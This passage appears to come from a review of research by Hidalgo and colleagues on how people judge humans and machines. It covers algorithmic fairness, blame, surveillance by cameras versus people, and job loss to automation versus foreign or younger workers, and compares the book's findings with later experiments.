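Bigman and colleagues also found less praise for algorithms, as in the book. When a company hired an unusually high share of women, positive evaluations averaged 51 out of 100 if a specialist had screened the applicants and 42 if an algorithm had. In this story, though, the specialist or algorithm systematically rated women higher than men, which some readers would call a correction and others a new bias.

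The book's scenarios don't specify which definition of fairness "fairer" refers to. Hidalgo and colleagues show that such definitions can conflict. In their example, two groups of equal size apply for loans, and 40 percent of the first group would repay, compared with 20 percent of the second. A bank that lends to 20 percent of each group treats them equally by one definition, but it must reject half of the reliable borrowers in the first group. If it lends to everyone who would repay, it wrongly rejects nobody but gives the first group twice as many loans.

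Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, tested how far people disagree about algorithms that favour historically marginalized groups, favour privileged groups or treat everyone equally. In two experiments with 1,193 participants, the algorithms helped companies choose whom to interview or courts decide on bail. Participants across the political spectrum liked equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged.

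Participants disagreed about algorithms that favoured marginalized groups. In hiring, liberals rated these algorithms as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated them as badly as discrimination. In the bail experiment, racial minorities and the dominant racial group disagreed. The average ratings in the book's corrected-bias scenarios could hide a similar split, especially if some participants took "fairer" to mean preferential treatment. Lima and colleagues didn't include a human decision-maker for comparison, so their experiments can't show whether people would be more forgiving of a manager who did the same.

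### Blame for the people behind the algorithm

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found that worse harm only slightly increased the blame people gave an algorithm. If people judged machines by outcomes, the increase should have been much larger. The paper reports three studies with 1,153 participants, one on hiring and two on emergency care. In the medical stories, an AI system classifies a patient as non-critical, and the patient then either gets medication after a long wait or dies. A death increased blame for the AI somewhat, but it increased blame for the hospital more.

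The researchers also varied the reason the AI gave for its decision. When it gave the patient's or applicant's gender or race as the reason, people blamed the developers and users more but hardly changed their blame of the AI. The best predictor of blame for the AI was whether participants thought a machine could be blamed. A statistical model that included participants' explanations of their ratings explained 44 percent of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3 percent without them. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because someone who has just given the AI no blame is likely to write that machines can't be blamed.

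These results are compatible with the book's findings on harm, because Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha measured how much people blame an agent, not how wrong they consider an act. People can think an algorithm's decision was terrible and still blame whoever built it or chose to use it.

Responsibility can also shift towards a person who merely works alongside an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants that a bank's lending team had discriminated against applicants, but not which team member was at fault. The team consisted of either two people or a person and an AI. In one study, 302 participants imagined being on the team and took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI (48 versus 41 out of 100). In another, 601 participants judged somebody else's team and rated the human's responsibility at 64 with an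 AI teammate and 55 with a human one.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. In their account, people think an AI works within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one who could have acted differently. They didn't preregister the studies, but the result resembles the one for cars with both a human and a machine driver, where people also blame the human more.

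## Surveillance and job loss

In the scenarios on accidents and discrimination, participants judged something that a person or machine had done. In the 19 scenarios on surveillance and job loss (S43 to S61), they judged a system or service that an organization was introducing, or a manager's decision to replace staff. Hidalgo and colleagues didn't ask how harmful or intentional these 19 scenarios were, so the moral function doesn't cover them.

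### Human observers and cameras

Five scenarios compare human observers with facial recognition systems or robots. Participants said how comfortable they were with the system, how morally wrong or right it was and whether it violated people's privacy. They also said whether they would use it or recommend it to a friend.

| Setting | What the observers do | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|
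| School (S43) | Watch students in class and track their attendance, emotions and attention | Humans, strongly |
| Public transport (S44) | Check riders' faces against their ID photos, because students have been sharing free passes with relatives | Humans, strongly |
| Mall (S45) | Screen everyone who enters or leaves, to reduce shoplifting | Neither, though machines seemed to violate privacy more |
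| Hotel pool bar (S46) | Recognize guests to keep track of their bills | Neither, though machines seemed to violate privacy more |
| Airport (S47) | Register the face of everyone who enters and track their movements | Machines, mildly |

Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people are protective of children's privacy, and that they expect some surveillance in malls and hotels, whoever carries it out. They think people may be warier of human observers at the airport because those observers have the coercive power of government behind them. But the transport inspectors in S44 also work for the government, and participants strongly preferred humans in that scenario. Concern for children doesn't easily explain this exception, because the inspectors check every rider.

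Familiarity may explain the pattern better. Teachers already take attendance and notice who is bored, and inspectors already check tickets, so the human versions of S43 and S44 change little. At an airport, cameras are familiar, but having enough officers to follow everyone who walks in would be strange. This explanation is also a guess, and it doesn't fit the hotel bar well, since few people have met a robot bartender.

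The paired versions also differ in more than who is watching. In the mall story, the guards or the facial recognition system "remembers most of the faces screened". A guard's memory is vague and fades, but a system could keep a permanent, searchable record that the mall can copy or hand to the police. The scale of surveillance can differ too. *Peeping HALs Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* gives the example of telephone surveillance, which needed one listener per call until voice recognition let a computer monitor thousands. Participants who thought the mall's cameras violated privacy more than guards did may simply have pictured more surveillance.

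*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests that organizations introducing electronic monitoring make its rules more transparent, so that people see it as replacing human surveillance rather than intensifying it. The book's stories leave participants to decide which of these the system does. Hidalgo and his co-authors acknowledge that they don't know how participants pictured the observers, and that describing privacy safeguards might have changed the answers.

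Participants had no strong preference between human specialists and an AI system in three scenarios about services that use customers' data. A grocery company predicts what each customer will buy (S48), a dating site arranges a weekly blind date (S49) and a travel company chooses a prepaid holiday (S50). The questions were about trusting, using and recommending the service, and none mentioned privacy. The answers suggest that people would let a machine choose for them about as readily as they would let a person, but they don't show whether people care who sees their data.

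In S51, a political party proposes to give every citizen a score that affects their credit, university admission and chances of a government job. The score comes either from a hotline where people anonymously report each other or from "AI and big data". Participants rejected both versions but disliked the hotline more. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that people could use a hotline to hurt rivals, and that social norms discourage informing on others. Either reason would be enough to explain the result without any preference for machines. This scenario is the weakest comparison of humans and machines in the group, because a hotline and a database collect different information from different sources.

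### Later experiments on monitoring

Experiments on monitoring at work have produced opposite results. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) report five experiments with 3,499 participants, who were more willing to accept tracking when only an algorithm analysed the data. In one, 215 MBA students compared two job offers from companies that tracked employees' social interactions with a badge. The offers differed only in how the badge was used. On average, the students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 out of 7 when an algorithm controlled the badge and 2.66 when a human analyst did. They expected to feel freer under the algorithm because they worried less that people would judge them. Neither offer was attractive, though, and in a follow-up study people preferred a company that didn't monitor them.

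In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) found more resistance to algorithms. They had groups of students think up ideas for a theme park over Zoom while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that its members weren't producing enough ideas. Students then worked alone, and those under AI monitoring came up with 6.07 ideas on average, compared with 8.37 for those under human monitoring. About 31 percent of the AI group criticized the surveillance in their feedback, compared with 7 percent of the other group.

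In that study, the research assistant came and went and spoke aloud, while the AI stayed in the meeting and sent text. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the study with both monitors present throughout and sending written messages. The students monitored by AI again had fewer ideas (6.18 versus 7.74) and felt less free. Few students criticized the surveillance this time, but all who did were in the AI group.

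The purpose of the monitoring explains some of the disagreement. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre that analysed their calls. When the aim was to evaluate them, people felt less free under an algorithm than under a human, but when the aim was to help them improve, there was no significant difference. Purpose can't explain all of the disagreement, because Raveendhran and Fast also varied it, and their participants were more willing to accept the algorithm even when the employer would use the data for personnel decisions.

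A more important difference may be whether the human is added to the machine or replaces it. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, a device collects the data in both versions, and the human version adds a person who looks at it. Schlund and Zitek instead compared a machine with a person who does the watching. People may dislike both having a colleague read their badge data and having software take over from a supervisor. The book's camera scenarios are closer to Schlund and Zitek's design, which is consistent with the preference for humans in schools and on public transport.

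For *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026), a nationally representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults read about a factory where human supervisors, an AI system or both monitor workers' safety, watching for faulty machines, missing protective gear and tired workers. Respondents thought that AI alone would be about as effective as the supervisors but would respect workers' privacy much less, by about 0.45 standard deviations. Adding a human to the AI made almost no difference.

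If people had objected mainly to a person seeing the data, they should have rated the combined system worse than AI alone. But Nikolova's respondents were judging somebody else's workplace, and might have worried more about human judgement if they had been monitored themselves. She also had not planned to test privacy as an outcome, and analysed it only afterwards. Even so, all three systems had the same stated functions, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a guard's memory with a camera's.

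Studies that ask people directly about privacy also conflict. *I'll Be Watching You*, a conference abstract by Schlund and Zitek (2021), reports four studies in which people felt that AI monitoring invaded their privacy more than monitoring by human managers. In *When Being Human Backfires*, Mikhailova and Söderlund (2025) found the reverse for customer service in two experiments with 378 participants. They attribute this to people seeing more of a mind in a human agent, which makes a privacy violation seem more severe. In the book's hotel scenario, participants thought robots violated privacy more, but the hotel staff only keep track of bills and don't misuse what they learn.

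A study of traffic cameras gives another reason to doubt the book's explanation of the airport result. In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people in China, Europe and the United States about two camera systems, one in which human operators analyse the footage and one in which AI does. Among the 203 Americans, acceptance averaged 4.86 out of 7 for the human operators and 3.74 for AI. Europeans also preferred the operators, while the 197 Chinese respondents accepted both about equally (4.99 and 5.04). If Americans generally preferred machines to human observers with government power, they should have accepted the AI system more than the human one.

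The difference between countries is what Ho expected when he criticized the book for neglecting culture. But the samples weren't representative, and the two systems did somewhat different jobs. The operators watched for accidents, while the AI also detected rule violations and picked out information about vehicles and pedestrians. Some of the American and European opposition may therefore have been to stricter enforcement.

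### Jobs lost to machines and to other people

In the job loss scenarios, a human manager makes the decision in both versions, which differ only in who or what replaces the workers. Participants said whether they approved of the change, whether they would ban it and how morally wrong or right the manager's action was. They also said whether it changed their opinion of the organization, whether they thought others would approve and whether they would have done the same as the manager.

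In four scenarios, several local people lose their jobs to either foreign workers or technology. A resort staffs its poolside bars with temporary foreign workers or with vending and cooking robots (S52), and a nuclear power plant brings in foreign technicians or an AI operating system (S53). A trucking company switches to temporary foreign drivers or autonomous trucks (S54), and a school brings in foreign teachers or uses robot teachers in some classes (S55).

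Participants were generally more accepting of the technology. The gap was largest in trucking, where they were much keener to ban the foreign drivers than the autonomous trucks. It was smaller at the resort and smaller still at the power plant. There was no gap at the school, where participants strongly disliked both options. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that this may be a floor effect, meaning that both sets of ratings were too low to leave much room for a difference.

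Hidalgo told City Journal that the effect is slightly weaker in knowledge-intensive industries, and that people accept foreign nuclear technicians more readily than foreign truck drivers. This may partly explain a narrower gap, but the gap can also narrow because people like the technology less. An AI system running a nuclear plant raises safety concerns, and a robot teacher may seem a poor substitute for a person whatever it costs. Four scenarios are too few to separate the effect of the skill a job requires from the effect of how much people want a human to do it.

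The next six scenarios (S56 to S61) cover a law firm's clerical work, software maintenance, hospital scans, manufacturing, film animation and fund management. In each, the employer cuts costs and fires local staff in one of five ways:

- It buys an AI system or other technology.
- It opens its own branch in a low-income country (offshoring).
- It hires a foreign contractor (outsourcing).
- It brings in foreign workers on temporary visas.
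- It replaces older workers with younger ones.

Participants objected least to job losses caused by technology, though they still reacted negatively to them. Offshoring drew the next least opposition, followed by outsourcing, and participants reacted particularly strongly against losing jobs to foreign or younger workers. The results were similar across the six industries, which makes them more convincing than a gap in any single scenario.

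A ban is also a blunt policy to ask about, since someone who wouldn't ban autonomous trucks might still want to tax them. Hidalgo and colleagues discuss the argument for such a robot tax: heavy taxes on wages reward employers for automating, which shrinks the tax base. The argument is weaker if displaced workers find other jobs and keep paying tax. The survey didn't ask about a robot tax or a universal basic income, which the book also considers, so it can't show which response to automation people would support.

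### Why technology drew less opposition

Hidalgo and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. One is that people may see technological change as inevitable, because it seems futile to compete with a machine built for the task. That could explain why fewer of them want a ban, but not why they react strongly against younger workers, since younger people eventually take over almost every job.

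Hostility to outsiders would explain the opposition to foreign workers. But offshoring and outsourcing also send work to foreigners, and participants opposed them less than bringing foreign workers into the country, so hostility to immigration fits the ranking better than hostility to foreigners in general. Neither explains the opposition to younger workers, because nothing in the stories suggests that they are foreign.

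Participants may also have thought it exploitative to profit from low wages. This explanation covers both foreign and younger workers, and it fits the words people chose for these stories, which were mainly about fairness. As with discrimination, people may judge humans more harshly than machines when something seems unfair. But a branch in a low-income country is the most obvious case of profiting from low wages, and participants disliked it least of the four human options. Replacing older workers with younger ones may instead seem unfair because it singles people out by age.

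The remaining suggestion is that people see technology as progress and cheap labour as a step backwards. This could explain why technology came first, but not how people ranked the other four options or why they disliked robot teachers so much. Several of these reasons probably matter, to different degrees for each option. An experiment could separate them by varying one feature at a time, for example by telling some participants that the foreign drivers would earn the same wages as the local ones.

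The human replacements in the book are all foreign workers, younger workers or cheaper workers abroad. None is an ordinary local worker of similar age and pay. This may be why the book's results seem to conflict with *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), in which Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found that participants preferred other people's jobs to go to humans rather than robots. The book's participants were also judging other people's job losses, but they preferred replacement by technology. They most likely objected to the particular kinds of human replacement offered, which doesn't mean they would choose a machine over any person.

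Granulo and his co-authors also found that the preference reversed when people thought about losing their own job. Losing it to a robot threatened their self-worth less, although they saw it as a greater threat to their economic future. The book's survey asked participants to imagine being the manager but never the worker. It also took place when an AI legal system or AI animation software was still remote from most people's jobs. Hidalgo and his co-authors suggest that being replaced by foreign or younger workers may have felt more imminent to participants than being replaced by machines. If that partly explains their answers, the preference for technology should weaken as more people see AI do their own work.
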